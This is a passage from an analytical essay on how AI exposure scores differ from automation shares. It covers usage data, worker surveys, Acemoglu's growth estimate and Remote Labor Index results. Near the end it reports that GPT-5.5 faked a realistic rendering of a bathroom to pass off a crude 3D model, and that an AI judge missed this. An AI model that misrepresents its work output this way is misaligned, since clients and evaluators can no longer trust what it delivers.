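| Computer and mathematical occupations | 33% | 33–66% | 0–33% |

The larger group could therefore have this score with no automated use at all. The last column isn't an automation share either, because $p$ is a fraction of conversations with Claude. If programmers do a task a million times and Claude's automated conversations cover a thousand of them, the automation share is 0.1% even if $p$ is 100%.

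Anthropic compares the 33% with a theoretical exposure of 94% and concludes that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. Part of the gap comes from how the two scores weight tasks. If people used Claude for every task in these occupations that passed the time-halving test, but always worked together with it, the observed score would be 47% to 50%. It could reach 94% only if most of the use were automated. The 61-point gap therefore doesn't measure the share of work that AI could do but isn't doing.

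About 30% of workers are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. Their tasks appear too rarely in the data to reach the minimum threshold. Some of these workers may still use AI, either on Claude below that threshold or on other platforms. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 11.3% of fast food and counter workers and 13.8% of janitors and building cleaners use generative AI for their jobs. The lowest rate among occupations with at least 20 respondents is 5.3%, for animal caretakers. A zero also doesn't rule out automation by robots or other machines.

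### The filter from 2023

Requiring beta to be at least 0.5 makes the comparison between theoretical and observed exposure partly circular. A task rated zero in 2023 has zero observed exposure no matter how often people use Claude for it, so researchers can't use the observed data to find tasks that the ratings missed. Neither score would change even if an AI agent learned to do such a task from start to finish and every firm adopted the agent.

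The filter also affects tests of the ratings. Mouchel and colleagues tested how well the 2023 ratings distinguished tasks with positive observed exposure from tasks without it. In pairs with one task of each kind, the task with positive exposure had the higher rating about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. But every task with positive exposure had already passed the filter. When they compared only tasks rated feasible, the figure fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

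Anthropic has some evidence that doesn't depend on the filter. Across four earlier reports, 97% of Claude use fell into tasks with a beta of 0.5 or 1. The filter removes the other 3%. So the ratings identify the kinds of work that people bring to Claude. But a few tasks account for much of the use, so the percentage could be high even if the ratings were wrong about many rarer tasks, as long as they were right about programming and writing.

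### Adding success rates

A task can appear in the data even if Claude usually fails at it. In its January report, Anthropic therefore calculated "effective AI coverage", which it defines as the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully. In simplified notation,

$$V = \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the task's share of working time, adjusted for how frequently workers do it, and $s_i$ is Claude's success rate. Tasks that don't appear in the data add nothing. If a worker spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on one task and Claude succeeds at it 80% of the time, that task alone contributes 60 percentage points.

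An occupation's score can differ greatly from the share of its tasks that appear in the data. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear, but these workers have one of the highest scores because one of the two, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of their time and Claude does it well. Half of microbiologists' tasks appear, but they score lower than this would suggest because their most time-consuming work is hands-on research with laboratory equipment.

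Effective coverage is closer to an automation share than observed exposure is, because it is measured as a share of the worker's time and does not count failures as coverage. But it measures what Claude might do, and an 80% success rate does not mean that 80% of a task is automated. A person may have to check all the results if nobody can tell in advance which 20% will be wrong.

The success rates are also uncertain. Claude itself judges whether it succeeded, and it rated 67% of app conversations and 49% of API records as successful. Users choose which problems to bring, so if they avoid those they expect to fail, the rates will be too high for the task as a whole. Each API record contains only one request and reply, which gives Claude no chance to correct a mistake. All of these conversations took place before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates may understate what later models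 can do.

A successful conversation may not replace any work. Anthropic notes that AI probably substitutes for manual work when it enters data for a clerk, but that it's much less clear how a conversation matching the task of giving a lecture affects the time a teacher spends lecturing.

### What the user wants and what the AI does

As the lecture example shows, it can be unclear whose work a conversation represents. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, relates each conversation to work through both the user goal, which is the task the person is trying to accomplish, and the AI action, which is the activity the AI performs.

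Suppose an office worker asks Copilot how to clear a paper jam. The user's goal is to get the printer working, and the AI's action is to explain how to use equipment. A score based on user goals would count this as AI assistance with operating office machines, while a score based on AI actions would count it as technical support or training. Under either score, the worker still has to open the printer and remove the paper.

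AI actions are the better starting point for an automation share because they describe what the AI did. If Copilot explains how to fix a printer, for example, the explanation might replace a call to the IT department, in which case the automated work was a support technician's, not the user's. It might also replace nothing, if the user would otherwise have used another printer. Neither score distinguishes between these cases, and neither includes how often people did the same work without Copilot.

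### Asking Claude users what AI can do

Surveys can cover work that chat logs don't record. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions.

The survey question closely matches the definition of an automation share, if that means the share of tasks AI could do now. Anthropic found that the answers were generally higher than observed exposure for the same occupations and lower than theoretical exposure. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

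These estimates are opinions from an unusual group. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five sessions. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work, perhaps because experienced workers do more work that depends on judgment and context.

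People who used Claude in a more automated way gave higher estimates. They may have learned what AI can do by handing over whole tasks, or they may have handed over tasks because they already trusted it. The survey doesn't show which. Respondents chose among five broad bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", so the averages depend on Anthropic's decision to treat each answer as the midpoint of its band.

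### A representative survey of workers

Bick and colleagues reached both AI users and non-users through the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that they designed and weighted to match the national population. They asked about AI use by task in August and November 2025 and in February and May 2026, with about 5,000 respondents each time.

Workers can't answer questions about thousands of tasks, so they first give their occupation and then see its ten most important O\*NET activities. They select the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. The adoption rate for a task is the number of workers who use AI for it divided by the number who do it. The chat logs lack this denominator, although it counts workers, not how many times they do the task.

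By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues call its adoption "widespread but shallow". Across all four survey waves, more than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but in about 60% of occupations fewer than half of workers used AI (weighted by number of workers). Rates for individual tasks were lower. Only 2.8% of tasks had a rate above 50%, and the highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

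In the survey, 81% of computer programmers said they used AI at work. This is close to their observed exposure of 75%, but the two figures measure different things. A programmer who regularly asks AI one small question counts the same in the survey as one who leaves entire projects to an agent.

For some office jobs, the two sources differ sharply. Data entry keyers have an observed exposure of 67%, but only 27% of them reported using AI. Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of all occupations, and 30% of them used AI. One explanation is that firms automate this work through the API, in systems that the remaining employees don't use. Massenkoff and McCrory say they increasingly see the main tasks of customer service in API traffic.

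This points to a limit of any worker survey as a measure of automation. If a firm transfers a task completely to AI, its employees no longer do the task, so they drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. The survey may also miss AI that people don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on adoption.

### How much exposure explains adoption

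Bick and colleagues compared their adoption rates with the main exposure scores. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each score accounts for. The first three rows use GPT-4's ratings from 2023.

| Exposure score | Variation across occupations | Variation across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Beta | 40% | 34% |
| Zeta | 50% | 44% |
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | 53% | – |
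| Webb's patent score | 23% | – |
| Suitability for machine learning | 0.6% | – |

Scores that give credit for extra software account for much more of the variation in AI adoption between occupations than alpha does, and the best account for about half. This supports using them to predict where people adopt AI, but not how many do. If adoption in every occupation were one tenth of zeta, zeta would account for all of the variation but would still be ten times the actual adoption rate.

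The scores are much weaker at predicting what individuals do. A worker's occupation accounts for less than 18% of the variation in whether they use AI at work, and the zeta score accounts for about 8%. The task accounts for 11% of the variation in use, while the task and the worker together account for 44%. Age, sex, race and education explain very little of the difference between workers doing the same task.

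To explain the gaps, Bick and colleagues assume that a worker adopts AI for a task if the productivity gain outweighs the barriers to adopting it. These barriers include having to learn how to use AI, confidential data, legal requirements and fixed procedures. Two tasks with the same exposure can therefore have very different adoption rates.

The gap is clearest for receptionists, whose zeta would predict an adoption rate of 54%, but whose actual rate is 8%. For prescribing medical treatments or devices, the predicted rate is 26% and the actual rate is 5%. Construction equipment operators have a higher rate than predicted, at 61% rather than 20%. Some of these gaps may be noise, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With 20 respondents, a rate of 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

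### When chat logs choose the wrong task

Bick and colleagues also compared the tasks that workers reported with those that appear in logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. They calculated what share of AI use in each source went to each of 332 broader O\*NET activities. The survey's shares have correlations of only 0.34 with Claude's, 0.11 with ChatGPT's and 0.10 with Copilot's. Correlations between the logs are also low, from 0.08 to 0.38.

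A few activities with very general names cause much of the disagreement.

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Design computer or information systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

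Only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing as an activity. Many more people edit, but for most jobs O\*NET includes editing in broader tasks, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents. The software that sorts conversations uses their text, usually without information about the user's job. If an economics professor asks for help with data, the work would fall under O\*NET's task of researching a topic in their field. The software is likely to label it data analysis, which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

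These errors carry over to scores for occupations. A lawyer's request to edit a contract may raise the score of editors, while the lawyer's drafting task stays below the threshold of 100 observations. Massenkoff and McCrory split conversations between similar tasks, which may help if two descriptions are nearly the same, but "edit documents" and "draft legal documents" describe work at different levels of detail. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation scores based on chat logs are likely to be inaccurate.

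The survey is also an imperfect standard because it covers only ten activities per occupation, relies on self-reports, and leaves out personal use. Differences between the platforms' users probably contribute to the disagreement too. When Bick and colleagues combined the activities into 37 broader groups, the survey's correlation with Claude's data rose from 0.34 to 0.54 and with ChatGPT's from 0.11 to 0.54. Much of the disagreement therefore remains even when the exact choice of task matters less.

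### How usage can understate capability

Claude's users are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut measure this by dividing an occupation group's share of conversations by its share of employment. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations and 3.4% of US jobs, a ratio of about 9. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs, a ratio of 0.08. This imbalance affects observed exposure mainly through the minimum of 100 observations, which a task reaches more easily if the people who do it already use Claude.

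The mix also differs between products from the same company. Among business users of Claude, the share of conversations about computing rises to 52%. Yin and Ogut report that replacing consumer data with business data reverses the sign of an estimated employment effect. They conclude that usage data capture augmentation among a platform's users better than substitution across the workforce. If another company's AI takes over a worker's task, that worker may never appear in Claude's data.

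Use can also be low for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. This task has a full point in the 2023 ratings, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up, but they haven't observed Claude doing it. Laws, missing software connections and the need for a person to check the result can all keep use at zero. Zero may be the correct automation share if the share is based on what AI does now, but it may be far too low if the share is based on what AI could do.

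AI use can grow without any improvement in AI. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, people who had already used AI six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs and backgrounds. Workers were also more likely to use AI for a given task if AI use was common for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues interpret this as learning that carries over from one task to the next, although early users may have been keener to begin with. If they are right, part of any increase in usage comes from people getting used to AI, and a model that attributes the whole increase to better AI will overestimate how fast AI is improving.

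## What must be added to turn exposure into automation

Neither task ratings nor usage records show how much of a job AI does without a person. To work this out from exposure labels, a researcher also needs to know how much time AI saves on each task, how many hours or how much pay the task accounts for, whether a person still does or checks it, how often the AI succeeds, and whether the software the raters imagined exists.

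A claims officer at an insurance company works 40 hours a week on five tasks, all of them core tasks.

| Task | Hours a week | Label | Hours left if AI halves exposed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters and reports | 12 | E1 | 6 |
| Searching the company's records | 10 | E2 | 5 |
| Visiting clients | 8 | E0 | 8 |
| Translating documents | 6 | E1 | 3 |
| Answering routine enquiries | 4 | E2 | 2 |
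| Total | 40 | | 24 |

Two of the five tasks are E1 and two are E2. If every task counts equally, alpha is 0.40, beta is 0.60 and zeta is 0.80.

### Time saved beyond one half

If a language model saves exactly half the time on both E1 tasks, the officer gains 9 hours a week, or 22.5% of the job. If suitable software also halves the time on the two E2 tasks, the total gain is 16 hours, or 40%.

These are minimum figures, because a task that AI speeds up tenfold gets the same label as one it speeds up twofold. At most, AI could remove all 32 hours of exposed work and also save some time on client visits. Eloundou and colleagues describe E0 as little or no time saved, but they have no separate label for a saving of 40%, so such a task also gets E0. AI could therefore save at most just under 4 of the 8 hours of visits, which puts the upper limit for the whole job at 36 hours, or 90%.

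More generally, let $x$ be the share of working hours in exposed tasks and $S$ the share of hours that AI saves. Then

$$0.5x \le S \le x + 0.5(1-x) = 0.5 + 0.5x.$$

For the claims officer, $x$ is 0.8 and $S$ is between 0.4 and 0.9. The ranges for different jobs overlap. In a job with no exposed tasks, AI could still save almost half the working time, and in a job where every task is exposed, it might save only half.

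The lower limit also holds only if the raters are right. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a study of what rapid AI adoption could do to the economy, cites controlled experiments in which AI sped up tasks by 14% to 56%. Most of that range is below one half. If AI saved the officer only a quarter of the time on exposed tasks, the gain would be 8 hours instead of 16.

### Hours, pay and task counts

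The officer's zeta happens to be 0.80 whether tasks are weighted equally or by hours. Weighting by hours raises alpha and beta only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.45 and from 0.60 to 0.625. But a colleague with the same five tasks may spend 24 hours a week visiting clients and half as long as the first officer on the other four. The colleague's zeta is also 0.80 if tasks count equally, but it is 0.40 by hours, and halving the time spent on exposed tasks saves 20% of the week instead of 40%.

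Growth models usually need weights based on pay. Within one job, the simplest assumption is that every hour is worth the same, so weighting by hours or by pay gives the same result, but across jobs the results differ. Suppose the officer earns \$25 an hour, an actuary at the same company earns \$75, and AI takes over four of the officer's hours and none of the actuary's. AI then does 5% of their combined hours but only 2.5% of their work when weighted by pay.

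Even within one job, treating every hour as equally valuable is a convenient assumption. The company pays \$25 an hour for routine enquiries because the person who answers them also writes reports, and a call centre might do the same work for \$15. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether time, skill or effort determines what an employer pays for a task. They divide each occupation's pay among its tasks using O\*NET's importance ratings, and this choice also affects the result.

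### Tasks that still need a person

Now suppose the company lets AI answer routine enquiries by itself, while the officer does the other four tasks with AI's help. The automation share is 4 hours out of 40, or 10%. The other three exposed tasks add nothing to it, although halving the time they take saves 14 hours.

Faster AI doesn't necessarily change this. If it translates a week's documents in a few minutes and the officer then spends two hours checking them, the time falls from six hours to two, well past the threshold for E1. But a person must still read every translation before it leaves the office, so the automation share is still 10%. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* lists checking, quality assurance, liability and the cost of integrating software among the reasons exposure differs from substitution.

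A firm may also keep people on a task because the last bit of accuracy is too expensive. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model this choice for computer vision (AI that interprets images). More data, longer training and larger models all improve accuracy, but each improvement costs more than the one before. A firm keeps paying until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and workers do the rest. Li and colleagues measure the remaining work by the uncertainty a person still has to resolve, such as which of several species an animal might belong to.

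The result depends heavily on how many categories a task involves. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks, sorting what they see into 15 categories or fewer. If firms in the same industry group shared a system, it would pay to replace nearly all of that work. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on two visual tasks with at least 250 categories each. AI would replace less than half of this work, and zoologists would still do part of both tasks.

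Partial replacement counts as automation only in some cases. If AI identifies the easy photographs and sends only the difficult ones to a zoologist, it has automated the easy part, and those hours belong in an automation share. If the zoologist still has to look at every photograph but does so faster, AI has automated nothing. Li and colleagues count the pay saved in both cases, so their figures for partial automation measure labour savings and are automation shares only in the first case.

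### Success rates and missing software

The 10% assumes that AI answers every enquiry correctly. Suppose the officer used to spend four hours a week on 40 routine enquiries, at six minutes each, and AI now handles 36 of them (90%) properly. If it flags the other four and passes them on, the officer spends 24 minutes a week on enquiries, and the automation share is 9%.

If nobody can tell which answers are wrong, the officer has to check them all. Let $t$ be the time an enquiry takes without AI, $c$ the time to check an answer, and $p$ the success rate. The average time per enquiry is then

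$$c + (1-p)\,t.$$

With two minutes per check, the task takes 2.6 minutes instead of six. AI cuts the time by 57%, so the task passes the time-halving test, but the automation share is zero because a person checks every answer. Being able to recognise errors matters more here than a few percentage points of accuracy.

The accuracy employers need varies between tasks. Svanberg and colleagues asked people who knew each job how well a worker has to perform to keep it, and about 40% of vision tasks needed accuracy above 95%. A system that is right 90% of the time could still assist with those tasks but could not replace the worker.

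Answering enquiries is also an E2 task, because the AI has to be connected to the company's records. Until someone builds that connection, the job's automation share is zero and the time saved is 22.5%, not 40%. Beta gives the task half a point whether or not the connection exists. That may be a reasonable average over many jobs, but it doesn't describe any particular job, which either has the software or doesn't.

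Someone must also have a financial reason to build the system. Svanberg and colleagues describe a bakery with five bakers who each earn \$48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. A camera and a trained vision system could do the checking, but they would save only about \$14,000 a year, far less than they cost to develop, install and maintain. The four hours of enquiries cost the insurance company \$5,200 a year per officer, so a custom system makes good financial sense if it replaces that work for five hundred officers, but little if it does so for only one.

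One job can therefore have all of these percentages:

| What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks that pass the test without extra software (alpha) | 40% |
| The same, plus half credit for tasks that need software (beta) | 60% |
| Tasks that pass with or without software (zeta) | 80% |
| Hours saved if AI halves the E1 tasks | 22.5% |
| Hours saved if AI halves the E1 and E2 tasks | 40% |
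| Hours of work that AI does alone, if it answers all enquiries | 10% |
| The same, if it passes on one enquiry in ten | 9% |
| The same, if the software doesn't exist or the officer checks every answer | 0% |

### What the confusion does to output

If AI saves a share $S$ of the time that a fixed bundle of work takes, output per hour is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-S}.$$

The bundle here is everything the claims officer used to do in a 40-hour week.

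| Assumption | Hours left per bundle | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers enquiries alone and doesn't help with anything else | 36 | 1.11 times |
| AI halves the E1 tasks | 31 | 1.29 times |
| AI halves the E1 and E2 tasks | 24 | 1.67 times |
| AI answers enquiries alone and halves the other exposed tasks | 22 | 1.82 times |
| AI does all exposed tasks alone (zeta read as an automation share) | 8 | 5 times |

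If we misread zeta as the share of tasks automated, the officer has only the client visits left to do and appears to get through five times as much work. If the other tasks instead take half as long, the officer gets through 1.67 times as much, a third of the first estimate.

Treating exposed tasks as automated overstates the productivity gain more as exposure rises. If 95% of hours go to exposed tasks, halving the time those tasks take multiplies output per hour by 1.9, while automating them multiplies it by 20. Halving task time can at most double output per hour, but the gain from automation grows without limit as exposure approaches 100%.

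The formula assumes that one person does the five tasks one after another, that the mix of tasks stays the same, and that the officer uses the hours saved to do more of the same work. A company could instead have 40 specialists, with 12 writing, 10 searching records, 8 visiting clients, 6 translating and 4 answering enquiries. If AI halves the time the exposed tasks take and nobody changes roles, the company can't handle any more claims, because the eight people who visit clients are already fully occupied. It reaches 1.67 times the output only by moving some of the others to client visits. If there are no more claims to handle, output stays the same and the company needs fewer hours of work.

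### Acemoglu's conversion

The best-known attempt to turn exposure scores into a forecast of growth comes from an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise productivity in the United States over ten years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), a study of translators working with language models, describes the estimate as the product of four numbers:

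| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | The ratings of Eloundou and colleagues |
| Share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | Svanberg and colleagues, on computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | The average of two experiments |
| Labour's share of costs in exposed tasks | 57% | Adjusted because tasks also use capital, such as equipment |

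The first two give the share of tasks that AI affects:

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \approx 0.046.$$

Multiplying this 4.6% by the other two gives the gain in productivity:

$$0.046 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007.$$

That is about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. For comparison, US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* The effect on GDP is somewhat larger, close to 1% over the decade according to MIT Sloan, probably because higher productivity also encourages investment.

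Acemoglu's conversion discounts exposure scores much more heavily than most uses of them do. As a rough illustration, 80% of the claims officer's work is exposed, but under his conversion AI would affect only about 18% of the work and save about 5% of labour costs, whereas halving the time spent on all the exposed tasks would save 40%.

MIT Sloan describes the 4.6% as the share of tasks that AI will be able to perform profitably. Acemoglu, in his own summary of the paper, calls such tasks "impacted", which is safer, because the inputs don't all refer to the same kind of change. The exposure ratings refer to saving a person at least half the time on a task, while the 23% refers to replacing the person. The 27% comes from experiments in which people did the work with AI's help, and it is below the 50% saving a task needs to count as exposed. So 4.6% is neither the share of tasks that AI assists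 with nor the share it does alone.

### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu multiplies shares by savings because of Hulten's theorem, a rule from growth accounting published in 1978. The rule is about total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it. If task $i$ accounts for a share $k_i$ of the economy's costs and becomes cheaper by a fraction $g_i$, the gain in total factor productivity is approximately

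$$\sum_i k_i\, g_i.$$

For example, if a task makes up 5% of costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 1% fewer resources. It can use the resources it saves to produce about 1% more.

People and firms will also respond by buying more of whatever has become cheaper. The theorem leaves this out because, in an efficient, competitive economy, the last hour of labour is worth about the same in every use, so moving a small amount from one use to another adds very little.

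This calculation doesn't depend on whether AI replaces people or helps them. If halving the time of two tasks saves as much as automating one task of the same size and cost, the theorem gives the same gain. Acemoglu can therefore estimate a small productivity gain without knowing what share of tasks is automated, and nobody can infer that share from the gain.

The approximation fails for large changes. In the claims officer's job, multiplying a cost share of 0.8 by a saving of 0.5 gives a gain of 40%, but the exact calculation above gives 67%. If AI did all the exposed tasks alone at no cost, the approximation would give 80%, but output per hour would rise by 400%. At Acemoglu's 0.7%, the error is negligible. The theorem also covers only cheaper versions of existing tasks, not new products or new kinds of work.

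### The 23% from computer vision

The second input, cost, cuts the estimate by 77%. Svanberg and colleagues identified 420 tasks that a computer vision system might do, such as inspecting products or interpreting medical images. For each task, they estimated the cost of building a system as accurate as an acceptable worker and running it for five years, then compared that cost with what a firm pays people for the same work. The system was cheaper for work that accounts for 23% of the pay for vision tasks. Vision tasks account for only 1.6% of all pay in US businesses outside farming, so the work worth automating accounts for about 0.4% of all pay in those businesses.

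Most of the remaining 77% is not worth automating because firms are too small to justify the cost of developing a system, which is largely the same whether it replaces the work of one person or a thousand. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and even a company as big as Walmart would leave about 15% of its vision work to people. With free data, free computing and minimal engineering, the share worth automating rises only to 49%.

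The 23% is based on costs at the time of the study and on systems that each firm builds for itself. MIT's article presents it as the share that firms could profitably automate within ten years, but Svanberg and colleagues simulated later years separately. Machines become cheaper than workers for half of vision work by 2026 if the cost of a system halves every year, but are still cheaper for less than half in 2042 if it falls by 10% a year. A ten-year forecast should use a figure from one of these simulations, all of which show the share rising.

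Sharing systems between firms makes an even bigger difference. If one system could do a given task for the whole US economy, automation would be worthwhile for tasks that make up 88% of vision pay. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, firms may refuse to share their data, and selling one product to thousands of separate companies is slow and expensive.

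Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier study, have since calculated new figures that allow for partial automation. If each firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of pay for vision tasks is worth automating, 2.4% fully and 8.4% partially. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. If one system per task serves the whole economy, 99.6% of that pay is worth automating. Li and colleagues stress that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, but in the economy-wide case 95.8% of the pay is worth automating fully and less than 4% partially.

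The share of exposed vision work that is profitable to automate fully can range from 2.4% to 95.8%, depending on how many firms use the same system. Acemoglu applies a number near the low end of this range to language models, but companies mostly share these models, so that insurers and hospitals use the same one to write letters.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that the vision results carry over because the two technologies are similar enough to have similar economic effects, and because adapting AI to each business is what makes it expensive. By its figures, 80% of vision tasks are technically feasible to automate, and 23% are also cost-effective to automate. The claims officer's job supports part of this argument, since a general model can translate documents straight away but can't search the company's records until someone connects it to them.

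Svanberg and colleagues also expect their approach to apply to language, but they point out two differences that make automation cheaper: language models carry over from one context to another much better than vision models do, and firms often already have the text needed to adapt them. Nobody had measured what fraction of language tasks needs no adaptation, and without that number there is little reason to think that 23% is right for language.

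### The 2023 snapshot and the size of the savings

Acemoglu's first input, 19.9%, comes from ratings made in 2023, but the formula applies it to a whole decade. Tasks labeled E0 in 2023 therefore contribute nothing to the estimate, even if AI becomes able to do them in the second year.

The level of exposure was already open to debate in 2023. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 15% of tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and 47% to 56% with additional software. Acemoglu's exposure figure is much closer to the first estimate. Replacing his figure with 50%, with his other inputs unchanged, would raise the ten-year productivity gain from 0.7% to 1.8%.

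The third input, a saving of 27%, is the average of two results measured in different units. In one experiment, customer service agents completed roughly 14% more tasks per hour with AI. In the other, writing tasks took 40% less time, which means 67% more output per hour, so the average gain in output is about 40%. If both results are converted to time saved, the average is about 26%. The 27% is therefore a reasonable estimate of costs saved but too low as an estimate of extra output.

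Savings may also grow as models improve. The 2024 study of translators estimated that the largest models then available would raise savings from 27% to about 40%, if other tasks benefited from larger models in the same proportion as translation. With Acemoglu's other inputs, this gives a productivity gain of about 1% over ten years.

A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), tested consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Each year of progress in the best models reduced the time that people needed by 8%. From this trend it projects an average productivity effect of 175.1% over the coming decade, and calculates the total gain as

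$$0.199 \times 1.751 \times 0.57 \approx 0.20.$$

This is about 28 times Acemoglu's estimate. Larger savings account for a factor of 6.5, and the other factor of 4.3 comes from not multiplying by the 23%. The paper calls the 19.9% "the share of tasks that can be automated", so it treats every exposed task as one that firms will find worth automating. But its experiments measured how much faster people worked with AI, not how much of the work AI did without them.

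Hulten's theorem is also less accurate for changes this large. A productivity gain of 175.1% means a task takes 64% less time. If people keep doing tasks in the same proportions, saving 64% of the labour in 19.9% of tasks raises total output by about 8%, not 20%. If they shift towards the tasks that became cheaper, so that each task's share of spending stays the same, the gain is about 12%.

### Aghion and Bunel's reply

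Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, answered an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper in two ways. Their first answer set exposure scores aside and compared AI with past technological revolutions. From this comparison, they expect AI to add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth every year for a decade. Productivity would then rise by about 8% to 14% over the decade, more than ten times Acemoglu's total.

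The comparison with history does not require converting exposure into savings, but it assumes that AI will affect productivity about as much and as quickly as earlier technologies did. Aghion and Bunel therefore also applied Acemoglu's formula, choosing the inputs from their own reading of the evidence. Because the formula is the same, any disagreement with Acemoglu here is about the inputs.

Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much room there is to disagree:

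| Inputs | Share of tasks affected | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 10.8% profitable to automate (Li and colleagues, separate firms) | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 88% profitable to automate (Svanberg and colleagues, whole economy) | 17.5% | 2.7% |
| 50% of tasks exposed (the 2023 ratings, with software) | 11.5% | 1.8% |
| 50% saving in labour costs (the minimum for an exposed task) | 4.6% | 1.3% |
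| The last three changes together | 44% | 12.5% |

The last row corresponds to about 1.2 percentage points a year, which is within the range that Aghion and Bunel derive from history. Its inputs are optimistic, particularly the assumption that one system can serve the whole economy, but they all come from the same studies that Acemoglu used. The formula would also give 12.5% if people still did all the affected tasks but in half the time, so productivity growth this fast could occur with no tasks automated.

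## Tests of exposure scores against AI performance and employment

Exposure scores come from judgments about what AI could do or from records of what people ask it to do. Some researchers check the scores by giving AI systems whole pieces of work and asking people whether the results are good enough. Others track employment in occupations with high and low scores.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

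In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Each project includes a client's brief, the files needed for the work, and a professional's finished version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost \$200, but a few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and \$633.

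To choose the projects, Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that involve physical labour, whose results can't be judged right away (such as improving a site's search ranking), or whose results evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end software). They collected 550 projects, mostly past work bought from experienced freelancers, and removed unsuitable ones, including any that required talking to people. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories.

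In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional. The RLI reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, using majority votes of three. But two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that evaluators would accept the same projects.

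At publication, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Scale Labs describes the most common failures as amateurish quality and incomplete work, such as truncated videos. Scores have risen quickly since then:

| AI system | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
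| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Small differences in the table mean little, since Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by one project.

Better models account for only part of the increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the 2026 tests gave agents up to 24 hours per project, professional design software, and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The spending limit rose from \$30 per project to \$50, or \$150 for Fable 5. The 2025 agents might have scored somewhat higher under these conditions.

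The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human results on older AI models, then applied it to two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, but human evaluators accepted only 6.3% and 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice this, and AI judges can't do that reliably.

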